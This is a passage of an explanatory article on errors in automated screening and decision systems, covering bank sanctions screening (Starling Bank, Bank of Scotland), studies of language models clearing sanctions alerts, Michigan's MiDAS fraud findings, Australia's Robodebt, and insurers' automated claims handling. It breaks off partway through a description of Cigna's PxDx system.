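The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, fined Starling Bank in 2024. According to its *Final Notice* (2024), a wrong setting dating from July 2017 made the bank's screening software compare individual customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or residency. That was 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, or about 1.3%. Starling's compliance staff found the fault on 30 January 2023, when a review showed that the software had raised no sanctions alert about any individual customer since 1 July 2022.

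The fault could not trigger an alert, because alerts appear only when a customer's name resembles a name in the search, and 3,049 names were missing from it. Finding no true matches would not have revealed the fault either, since most banks have no sanctioned customers and would expect to find none. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 95% of firms that screen customers had found no true match among their clients since 2022.

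A lack of false alarms is much stronger evidence of a fault. When Starling corrected the setting and searched its 3.5 million customers again in February 2023, it got about 48,000 alerts, about 14 per thousand customers. Seven months without a single alert should have looked impossible, but Starling didn't track alert volumes, so its managers had no figures to show them the problem.

Starling also had no method for testing the software at installation or later, and no record that anyone had tested it. The simplest test is to enter a fictitious customer under a listed person's name and see whether it triggers an alert. Testing one name picked at random from the list would have had a 98.7% chance of exposing this fault. Compliance staff did not review sanctions screening until early 2023, and the first internal audit of it came later that year.

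The FCA had already told Starling in March 2021 that the bank was screening customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, although its policy was to use the UK, EU, UN and US lists. Starling accepted the risk that a sanctioned person might move to the UK unnoticed and open an account, and gave little reason for doing so. The setting stayed in place for almost two more years, and at least one sanctioned person opened an account.

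Starling had also been screening payments with a tool designed for customers' names. To find out what it had let through, it had to recheck nearly four million past payments. The recheck produced 795,712 alerts, took until September 2024 and uncovered a number of potential breaches.

The £29 million fine also covers a separate breach. According to the FCA's summary of the case, Starling agreed in September 2021 not to open accounts for high-risk customers until its controls improved, but then opened more than 54,000 of them. That breach had other causes, such as confusion among senior managers about who was responsible, so the fine doesn't show how much the screening fault alone cost.

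### From a name search to an investigator

Sanctions screening is one of a bank's know-your-customer checks. In these checks the bank establishes who a customer is, who owns a company that wants an account, and how likely the customer is to be involved in financial crime. The sanctions part usually has three stages:

1. Software compares the customer's name with every name on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. A pair that scores above a threshold becomes an alert.
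2. A first-level analyst compares the customer's details, such as date of birth, with the list entry. The analyst clears the alert if the two are plainly different people and otherwise escalates it.
3. An investigator gathers more evidence and decides whether the customer really is the listed person. If so, the bank freezes the account and reports it.

Most of the work is in the second stage because people share names. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have identical names but different fathers and national identity numbers. A rule-based matching program gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

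Mistakes at different stages can combine, as they did in a case at Bank of Scotland that also involved no AI agent. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the UK Treasury that enforces financial sanctions, describes the case in *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026). In February 2023, a person under UK sanctions opened an account at Halifax, one of the bank's brands, using a UK passport that left out their middle name. The passport also differed from the sanctions list by two letters in the first name and one in the surname. Such differences are common when people write Russian names in English, but the search raised no alert.

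The bank also searched for politically exposed persons, such as ministers, whose position brings a greater risk of corruption. This search produced an alert on 7 February because the commercial list it used included the passport's spelling, but the bank did not begin a review until the 20th. The reviewer found that the customer had been under sanctions, then wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had.

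The reviewer had no explicit rule to pass every possible sanctions link to specialists, so the account stayed open until 24 February. Of the £76,000 paid into it, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February. The first error was in the search, but most of the money went through after a person had the relevant facts. OFSI imposed a £160,000 penalty.

### Telling similar names apart

A search that tolerates different spellings will also stop innocent customers. Conventional "fuzzy" matching measures how much two strings of text differ, for example by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. "Mellat Ins. Co." is 11 changes away from "Mellat Insurance Company", although both names refer to the same firm. "Mellot Insurance Corp.", a different firm, is only five changes away from "Mellat Insurance Company", so the count ranks the wrong firm as the better match.

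These names come from a test by two Federal Reserve economists, Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists. They paired each one with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant with the same meaning and a close variant with a different meaning, which gave 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o helped write the close variants, and the economists reviewed them. Eight other models then scored how likely each pair was to match.

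Averaged over a range of realistic thresholds, the four larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. The four smaller models raised 80% fewer false alarms than the fuzzy method and found as many matches. The fuzzy method was a strong one that combined several measures after expanding common abbreviations. Expanding "Ins. Co." helps a fuzzy method recognise the right firm but doesn't help it tell Mellat from Mellot, which may explain why the models still raised far fewer false alarms.

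Allen and Hatfield left out the names of individuals because judging how names sound across languages was beyond the study's scope. Their addresses and organisations came from only ten countries, all of which use the Roman alphabet. Their results therefore don't cover the kind of mistake that Bank of Scotland made. Half of their pairs were true matches, whereas almost all of a bank's alerts are false, so the percentages can't be converted into a number of alerts saved.

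Slow running times limit where a bank can use such a model. The larger models took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, which the fuzzy methods finished in seven milliseconds. At the larger models' pace, comparing Starling's 3.5 million customers with 3,088 listed people, one pair at a time, would take about 150 years. Allen and Hatfield suggest letting fuzzy matching decide the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a model. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, although they chose the cut-off scores on the same data they used for the test. It also means the model never checks a pair that fuzzy matching has dismissed.

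Smith and colleagues tested models on pairs of records, including records of individuals, from 293 sources such as sanctions lists and company registers. Human analysts had labelled about two-thirds of the pairs, and the other labels followed automatically from those decisions. The rule-based program missed 0.6% of true matches but wrongly matched about 62% of the pairs that were different. GPT-4o missed 0.9% and wrongly matched about 4%. Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, wrongly matched about 3% but missed 8% of true matches. A bank that switched from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 would have slightly reduced its investigators' work but let through nearly nine times as many listed people.

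### A test of first-level clearance

An analyst follows a written policy when deciding whether to clear an alert, rather than only judging whether two records match. The policy usually requires clear evidence before an alert is cleared, because a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary review. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested models on that task. Huyut works for a Turkish bank and studied open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers without sending customer data abroad. Each model received one alert at a time and returned one answer. These were not agents in the full sense, but an agent that cleared alerts would have to make the same decision.

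Huyut invented 12,200 customer records and checked them against 7,103 entries on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of these records, 1,200 were for people on the lists. Some had the name exactly as listed, while others had an alias, a typing error, a changed word order or a Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Half had a date of birth that matched the list, and the other half had a small discrepancy, such as the day and month swapped.

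The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some were namesakes born at least five years before or after the listed person. Others were "near-name" customers, who had the same date of birth as the listed person but a different, similar-looking family name. The rest were a general population with either common Turkish names or names made by recombining those on the list.

The policy allowed a model to clear an alert if the customer's date of birth conflicted with every date on the list entry, or if the names were genuinely different. Small date discrepancies and variant spellings were not enough.

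Huyut compared the models with three fixed rules. The first escalated every alert, and the second escalated only exact matches on date of birth. The third, the policy rule, applied the policy's test for dates correctly and escalated everyone whose date did not conflict, because it could judge names only by the similarity score.

All three models sent fewer innocent customers to investigators than the policy rule did. In the main test, the rule escalated 298 of the 1,653 innocent customers who had alerts. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash escalated 206, Qwen3.8-flash-next 86 and Gemma-4-31b only seven. The reduction came from the near-name customers, whom the rule always escalated because their dates matched.

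### The error that reversed the safety result

Huyut also pre-registered a safety test, recording it before running the models. A model would pass if the data showed that its miss rate was no more than two percentage points above the policy rule's. All three passed. The policy rule missed 1.8% of the listed people with alerts, and the models missed between 1.5% and 2.2%.

But the policy rule should have missed nobody, because Huyut meant to give every listed person a date of birth that the policy would accept. Huyut traced all the rule's misses to one mistake in the program that generated the customers. The program was supposed to change a single digit of the day, but when that produced an impossible or late date, it used the 18th instead. Someone listed as born on 31 March could become a customer born on 18 March, which the policy treats as a conflict. The mistake affected 21 customers,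 20 of whom had alerts.

The policy rule had correctly cleared those 20 customers, but the analysis counted them as misses by the rule. It also credited the models for escalating all or nearly all of them, against the policy. With these customers excluded, the policy rule missed nobody, and no model passed the test.

| Method | Listed people missed, original analysis | Listed people missed, faulty records removed | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
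|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate every alert | 0.0% | 0.0% | 135.5 |
| Exact-date rule | 49.1% | about 48% | 24.4 |
| Policy rule | 1.8% | 0.0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma-4-31b | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The miss rates cover only listed people for whom the name search raised an alert. The last column is useful for comparing the methods but not for predicting a real bank's workload, because Huyut deliberately included many namesakes and people with similar names.

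The models' estimated miss rates were between 1.6 and 2.2 points above the rule's, and the data could not rule out gaps of 2.5 to 3.2 points. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that the true gaps are more than two points. The second analysis is also weaker evidence than a new pre-registered test would be, because Huyut removed the faulty records after seeing the results and did not run the models on corrected ones.

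The mistake also shows that human review can miss faults. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the experiment's code, and Huyut reviewed all of it without noticing the error. A pilot run contained two affected customers, which raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8%, but nobody investigated. A simple rule whose correct result was known in advance eventually exposed the problem. A bank can do the same by running a fixed date rule alongside its AI model and investigating every case where their results differ on a date.

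### Three models, three ways to miss

With the faulty records removed, DeepSeek missed 21 of 1,097 listed people, Qwen 24 and Gemma 17. These totals are similar, but the models made different kinds of mistake.

In 18 of its 21 misses, DeepSeek treated the date as a conflict, usually because of a small discrepancy that it should have ignored under the policy. Smith and colleagues found the same tendency in other models, which treated dates one day apart as proof of different people. Gemma more often misjudged names, treating a reordered or mistyped name as a different name in 11 of its 17 misses.

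Qwen's misses are the hardest for a human reviewer to catch. In 17 of the 24, it correctly described the name as a variant and the date as compatible, which meant that it should escalate, but then it cleared the alert. A reviewer who read only the explanation would find nothing wrong. If the model has to record its findings in fixed fields, a few lines of code can catch the contradiction by comparing those fields with the decision.

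All three models described the date correctly in more than 98% of alerts, but ordinary code can compare two dates without error, and a mistake about the date can be enough to clear a listed person. Huyut's models were moderate in size and ran with reasoning mode off, so stronger models might well do better. Claude Opus 4.5's record on similar data is a reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

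### People the search never found

In Huyut's experiment, the name search missed more listed people than the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, or 6.9%, and the models never reviewed those cases. The models then missed between 17 and 25 of the rest, so the search accounted for roughly four-fifths of all misses.

These misses were concentrated in two kinds of name. The search found everyone whose name appeared exactly as listed, under an alias or in a different order. But it found only 69% of people with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name and 90.5% of those with a Turkish spelling of a Russian or other Cyrillic name. Each kind of name made up a sixth of the listed customers, so the 6.9% miss rate depends on the mix Huyut chose and would be higher or lower at a real bank. The errors are correlated, because a search that can't handle one style of spelling will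 keep missing people whose names follow that style.

Huyut added a second search that uses a language model to turn names into lists of numbers, with related names close together. This raised the figures to 74% for Arabic names and 96% for Cyrillic ones, and cut the overall share missed to 5.1%. It also increased the number of alerts by about a quarter, from 5,823 to 7,383. A bank that uses AI to clear alerts faster could use some of the time saved to handle the extra alerts from a wider search like this. In this test, the wider search would have caught about as many extra listed people as the models missed.

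Real screening systems have similar gaps. When the FCA tested firms' systems, 90% of alerts identified the right party when the name matched exactly, but only 75% did when the spelling varied slightly. Some systems left out one-word names or names containing digits. In others, a title such as "Dr" could push the match score below the alert threshold, or a long name could exceed the character limit and fail without an alert. Several firms had to ask their software supplier why a name had not triggered an alert.

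A human checkpoint after the search cannot catch the people the search missed, because they never reach the reviewer. A reviewer saw the Bank of Scotland customer only because a different search used a different list. Banks can find such people by running two searches with independent sources or by entering test customers with difficult names.

### Real cases at a payment company

Evidence from live operations is scarcer. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of error for an agent at TikTok Pay, a payment service rather than a bank. The test used 11,846 real alerts in the order they arrived, and 156 of them were true matches. The watchlists covered more than sanctions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, so the absolute figures are dated.

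The agent questions its own first answer, rates its confidence as high, moderate or low, and asks a human expert unless the rating is high. It stores the expert's explanation and uses it in later cases. He et al. varied how many questions the agent could ask.

| Set-up | True matches missed, of 156 | False alarms, of 11,690 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, no questions | 46 | about 4,050 |
| Agent, up to 1,000 questions | 17 | about 2,310 |
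| Agent, unlimited questions (it asked 3,121) | 9 | about 1,390 |

Expert help made a large difference, but even when the agent could ask as often as it needed, it missed nine true matches, or nearly 6%. It asked only when it doubted its answer, so it was probably confident in many of those nine errors. Accountants miss the same kind of error when they check only low-scoring suggestions.

The agent's clear advantage was speed. It took less than half a minute per case, while human experts took about 12 minutes. The study by He and colleagues scores the experts as perfect on both measures, presumably because it used their decisions as the correct answers, so it can't show how often people make mistakes.

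The damage from a false alarm depends on what the agent may do next. At TikTok Pay, a customer judged to match a watchlist entry normally cannot open an account. If the agent made that decision alone, it would turn away about 1,390 innocent people while stopping 147 real matches. If it could only send those cases to an investigator, the same errors would take up staff time and cause delays. Permission to refuse customers should therefore be set separately from permission to escalate them.

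### Code for dates, a model for names

Huyut proposes splitting the first-level decision so that ordinary code would compare the dates and the model would judge only the name. The model could clear an alert on the name alone only if it was confident and the name was not close to a spelling variant of the listed one. A further check would stop any decision that contradicted the model's own findings.

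Nobody has tested this arrangement, but Huyut's breakdown of the misses allows a rough estimate of its effect. Having code handle the dates would eliminate the misses caused by misjudged dates, and the consistency check would eliminate Qwen's contradictions. DeepSeek would then miss about three of the 1,097 listed people instead of 21, Qwen about one instead of 24, and Gemma 11 instead of 17. This assumes that each model would judge the names as before, which may not hold once its instructions change.

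Research on a related task offers some support. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) used a model to sort synthetic money-laundering alerts. It got the best results by requiring the model to cite retrieved evidence and testing whether its decision changed sensibly when key facts changed.

The condition about spelling is hard to apply. Near-name customers provided most of the saving over the policy rule, and by definition their names resemble a listed person's. If the bank escalates every name that might be another spelling, many of these customers will go back to the investigators and much of the saving will be lost. If it lets the model decide which names are only superficially similar, it relies on the judgement that Gemma got wrong. The proposal would probably work best as an adjustable limit, with the bank measuring misses and workload at several settings before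 choosing one.

Comparing dates in code also depends on the dates being accurate. The FCA found customer records with missing, incomplete or placeholder dates of birth. If an old system entered 1 January 1900 whenever a date was missing, the code would find a conflict with almost every person on the list and clear those customers. The code therefore needs to recognise placeholders and escalate those cases, along with any where the list gives no date. Huyut's experiment could not test how code handles missing list dates, because it used only list entries with a recorded date of birth.

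### Checking the alerts that were cleared

Usually, a person reviews every alert that the model escalates and none that it clears, so investigators correct false alarms but never see true matches that the model wrongly cleared. Huyut argues that human reviewers should sample the cleared alerts. EU rules due in July 2027 may also require meaningful human intervention for those alerts.

The same applies when people clear alerts. The FCA describes a bank whose analysts, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped mandatory escalation steps and missed a connection to a ship owner on a sanctions list. The FCA considers regular checks of alert outcomes good practice.

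A purely random sample will rarely contain a listed person. Gemma cleared about 1,660 customers in Huyut's main test, and 17 of them were listed, or roughly one in 100. At that rate, a reviewer would need to check about 300 cleared customers to have a 95% chance of finding one who was listed. Listed people are far rarer among a real bank's customers. If one cleared alert in 10,000 were a miss, the reviewer would need to check about 30,000 for the same chance.

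Reviewers can improve these odds by concentrating on the riskiest group of cleared alerts, those where the dates did not conflict but the model classed the names as different. Gemma cleared about 300 customers on this basis, and 11 of them (about one in 27) were listed people. A sample from this group would therefore find nearly four times as many misses as a sample of the same size from all cleared alerts.

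It also helps to check whether the reason for clearing an alert was valid, not just whether the customer was innocent. A model that treats a swapped day and month as a conflict will make that mistake mostly with harmless customers, because there are many more of them. If 2% of cleared alerts were cleared because of a placeholder date, a random sample of 200 would almost certainly include at least one, and the reviewer could spot the fault before it let a listed person through.

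To check for rare misses, a bank can plant fictitious customers based on real list entries, much as a firm can plant transactions to test its accountants. The test should start at the name search and use the spellings that real customers use. If Huyut's test had started with existing alerts, it would have missed the 83 listed people for whom the search never raised one.

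## Unemployment claims in Michigan: fraud findings made by software

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software find people guilty of fraud, penalise them and start collecting the money, often without a member of staff deciding the case. The agency later reviewed almost 63,000 findings from this period and reversed about 70% of them. Banks screening for sanctions most fear letting a listed person through, but a false finding of benefit fraud can do as much harm as missing a real case, because the person accused may have no job and little money.

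The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, programmed. It was not a language model or an agent. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in December 2020, describes how MiDAS worked and calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The case had not reached trial, so the parties still disputed some details.

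### Quarterly wages and weekly claims

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what people told the agency when they claimed benefits. The two records often covered different periods, because people claimed by the week and many employers reported wages by the quarter. When the agency had no weekly figures, it spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks.

Suppose a roofer earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. The software averages this over all 13 weeks, to about $462 a week, so the roofer appears to have hidden wages in all seven weeks of benefits despite reporting everything correctly. This method miscalculates weekly wages for anyone who loses or finds a job in the middle of a quarter, including many of the people an unemployment agency deals with.

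The agency found that one claimant, Khadija Cole, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and that it had overpaid her $362 in each. The court took this as evidence of income spreading. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the method but doesn't establish that she was innocent.

The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had recommended spreading wages when an employer didn't reply and the claimant gave no credible figures. The agency therefore filled gaps in its evidence with an assumption that counted against the claimant.

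### How silence became a finding of fraud

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online correspondence and 14 if they used paper mail. If no answer arrived in time, the logic tree required a finding that the claimant had knowingly deceived the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any mistake was unintentional. MiDAS could not judge intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

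The agency's older questionnaire had given facts about the allegation and warned that not replying would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did neither. Online claimants got it through an account on the agency's website, which they were told by email to check. Many had stopped claiming long before. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and her questionnaire came in May 2014. She admitted deleting the agency's emails from time to time because she was no longer seeking benefits. Kristen Mendyk had moved. Hyon Pak had answered three earlier questionnaires and ignored two more because he thought they were duplicates.

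Some people replied, but MiDAS never received their answers. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press article republished by Government Technology, reports such cases from appeal rulings the newspaper obtained. Nathan Gazza had faxed his form to the agency, where it went into a document system that MiDAS could not read. Other records seem to have gone missing when the agency moved data from its 30-year-old mainframe.

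Failing to reply is evidence of fraud only if guilty claimants do it more often than innocent ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged claimants committed fraud, and that 60% of the guilty and 50% of the innocent don't reply. Then 60 guilty and 450 innocent claimants are silent, so the chance that a silent claimant committed fraud is about 12%, only slightly higher than the 10% for everyone the software flagged. A missing reply is too weak a reason to close a case, but it is a good reason to escalate it to someone who can check the address, phone the claimant and ask the employer for weekly wages.

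CSG had suggested that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it. Even that plan would have encouraged automation bias, because an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. But the tender that CSG helped the state write required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021).

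### Penalties and collection

After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent a bill and two notices that had the same title and form number but different contents. The bill added a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment, so a wrong finding could cost a claimant five times that amount, before interest. Cahoo's bill was for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

The claimant had 30 days to appeal. If no appeal arrived, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then sent requests to the state and federal tax authorities for the claimant's tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages. Nobody had to confirm the finding before any of these steps. The head of the collections unit testified that she had no power to stop collection, and her staff told callers who questioned a finding to hang up and call another number.

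An appeal did not always stop collection either. Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Three months later, the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits all along, and it later returned the money.

### How many findings the agency reversed

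According to widely quoted figures, 93% of the fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those with some human involvement. Both figures are real, but they come from different stages of the agency's review.

| Stage of review | Type of finding | Reviewed | Reversed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | Fully automated | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Interim count, May 2017 | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
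| Final count, August 2017 | Fully automated | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Final count, August 2017 | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

*Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) gives the exact numbers for the first review. In May 2017, when the second review was half finished, the Associated Press (2017) compared the first review's rate of 93% with about 44% for the second. The agency's own figure for the second review at that stage was 47.5%, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

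The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count. The second rate ended at 44%, but by then the rate for fully automated findings had fallen from 93% to 85%, so the fair comparison is between 85% and 44%. If the final count includes the whole first batch, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining automated findings, compared with 93% of the first batch.

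The final count covers 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. Another 4,955 had gone through appeals, for a total of about 67,700 findings against almost 50,000 people in less than two years.

A fraud finding could be reversed even if the person had been overpaid. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The agency had an interest in describing its mistakes this way. But even by its own account, it had punished tens of thousands of people based on fraud findings it could not support.

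### What the gap says about human review

The two groups of claimants were different to begin with, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't by itself show that involving a person reduced errors. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Suppose 85% of findings are wrong when nobody can reach the claimant, and 44% are wrong when the claimant has given an explanation. If the agency passed the second group to staff who approved every finding, it would get exactly the gap it reported, even though the staff had prevented no errors.

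The figures could also understate what the staff achieved. An investigator's most useful work is clearing innocent people, but the reviews counted only findings of fraud. If an investigator reviewed 200 flagged claims and cleared 120, only the other 80 could appear in the reversal rate.

It is also unclear how much of the work a person did in some of these cases. Staff used the same logic trees as the software, so a person who followed them would also treat silence as fraud. In Mendyk's file, a staff account opened the cases, but the decisions are logged under "batch", the system's label for automatic changes. The cases changed stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings.

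The interim count is better evidence of what human involvement failed to catch. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Without these reversals, the rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. The same error recurred across cases, and having a person on each one did little to correct it while agency policy was to trust the average. Some of the 72% may have been real fraud, because the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers didn't.

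To measure what reviewers add, an agency would have to randomly assign flagged claims to either the software alone or the software plus a reviewer. It would then have to check both the cleared claims and the fraud findings, and let no one act on an automated finding until those checks were done.

### Fifteen months of warnings

Administrative law judges who heard appeals were the first people outside the agency to see the problem. On 29 April 2014, one of them threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker, Robert Kester, and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The agency's representative agreed that Kester had committed no fraud. Other judges described similar faults that summer, but each ruling settled only one person's case. The agency kept issuing automatic findings until August 2015.

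The state's Auditor General found that judges had upheld the agency in 8% of appeals over alleged misrepresentation, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In the other 92%, they reversed, dismissed or changed the finding, or sent it back to the agency. These results were reason enough to stop and check a random sample, although the error rate across all findings could have been lower than 92%, since innocent people have more reason to appeal and some of the returned cases may have been sound. At the 85% error rate that the agency eventually found, a sample of 20 automated findings would have contained about 17 wrong ones.

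Appeals were also slow, and the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Only about 7% of the fraud findings were resolved on appeal. Health insurers' refusals draw few appeals too, but in Michigan some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, long after the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off automatic findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not decide fraud cases. She replied that the agency had found no such limit in the rules, and the department formally ruled against the practice that November.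 The agency had used automatic fraud findings for nearly two years without settling whether they were legal.

### Refunds and lawsuits

The agency settled one federal lawsuit in early 2017 by agreeing to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds covered only money the agency had taken, and many people whose findings were reversed had paid nothing. In the interim count, the agency owed a refund in 13% of reversals.

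Compensation took much longer. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the state argued for years over whether people could claim damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could. The parties announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people were eligible for a share, according to their lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers.

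Cahoo's federal case was less successful. In 2023 an appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune from the claims. The court noted that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. FAST and CSG argued that the agency alone was responsible because it had set the rules. The trial court had found enough evidence for the claims against both companies to continue, and they were still open when the appeals court ruled.

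### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia made much the same mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, aimed to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to 2010. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that it relied heavily on averaging people's income, and that this was inaccurate and unlawful. A student who worked full time all summer and claimed benefits during term could appear to have earned wages all year. The department had the power to demand payslips and bank records, but it didn't have staff gather them before it raised a debt. Recipients had to find documents several years old to prove the debt wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that some letters gave no phone number and didn't explain how the debt had arisen.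 The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying on averaged income alone for almost three more years.

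## Insurance claims: automatic payment and assisted refusal

Michigan and Australia automated decisions to take money back from people. Some private insurers instead pay small claims automatically, without human review. Health insurers have also used software to help refuse claims, with a doctor signing the final decision. A wrong payment mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient with a large bill or without care.

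### Project Nemo and a freezer of spoiled food

When a storm cuts the power, many people claim for spoiled food on their home contents insurance. These claims are small and simple, but they arrive all at once, when claims staff are busy with damaged houses. In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia, which uses AI agents to prepare these claims. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura in Adelaide, who claims A$250 after a 20-hour power cut. Seven agents work on her claim. The mistakes in the table's last column are illustrations, not reported incidents.

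| Agent | Task | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Starts the work and receives the payout figure | Skips a check |
| Cyber | Oversees data security | Exposes a customer's details |
| Coverage | Checks that the policy covers spoiled food | Misreads an exclusion |
| Weather | Looks for a weather event that matches the claim | Uses the wrong suburb or date |
| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud | Flags an honest customer |
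| Payout | Works out the amount | Makes the same deduction twice |
| Audit | Reviews the process and summarises the agents' decisions for a person | Leaves out a doubtful finding |

Allianz designed the process for claims of up to A$500. The AI agents finish their work in under five minutes, and a claims professional then decides whether to pay.

Allianz reports that Nemo cut the time to process and settle a claim by 80%. These claims now take less than a day, down from four days or more by that account, or about seven days according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The agents need only minutes, so most of the old delay was probably time in a queue. In April, Allianz Australia (2026) more cautiously described Nemo as "piloted" in Australia and the time saving as potential.

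None of these accounts gives an error rate. Allianz says its managers use dashboards to compare the AI's outputs with the final outcomes of claims, so the company should know how often staff change a recommendation. Even that rate would be hard to interpret, because a very low one could mean either that the agents are very accurate or that staff approve whatever they see.

The person who decides Laura's claim works from a summary that the audit agent wrote. If the weather agent looked up the wrong suburb, the summary could be internally consistent but wrongly report that there was no storm. Her neighbours' claims would fail for the same reason. As a further safeguard, Allianz sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. A handler could spot the fault, but only if the same person saw several refusals from one street.

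### Claims paid with no person involved

Allianz goes further with pet insurance in Germany, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. Software reads the vet's invoice, checks details such as the date and policy number, and compares them with the policy. If the software is uncertain, it passes the claim to a person.

The American insurer Lemonade automates a slightly larger share. According to its annual filing to investors, the *2025 Form 10-K*, roughly 55% of its claims ran from start to finish without staff at the end of 2025. Its claims chatbot, AI Jim, pays some of these in as little as two seconds, and passes to staff any claim that it isn't authorized to settle or that raises concerns. The company also warns investors that its algorithms could overpay claims.

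The 55% figure covers automated claims, not all of which were necessarily paid. Lemonade (2021) promised never to let AI reject a claim automatically, because AI can be biased. But Mind Matters (2021) quotes another statement from the company, which said that the chatbot could reject claims "based on rules". The distinction between AI and rules gives claimants little protection, since Michigan's MiDAS was also a set of fixed rules. It matters more whether a refusal depends on a plain fact or on judgement. If a policy ended in March, it does not cover a theft in May, and a person would normally reach the same answer as the software. Deciding whether a repair was necessary takes judgement. Insurers' records can be wrong even about plain facts, so a customer who disputes them needs a person to talk to.

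### Cigna's PxDx: a signature every 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna has used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, for more than a decade. It is a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness, and it involves no AI agent. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how it worked, using internal documents and interviews with former staff:

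1. A patient has a test, and the claim reaches Cigna with codes for the test and the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the list accepts that test for that diagnosis.
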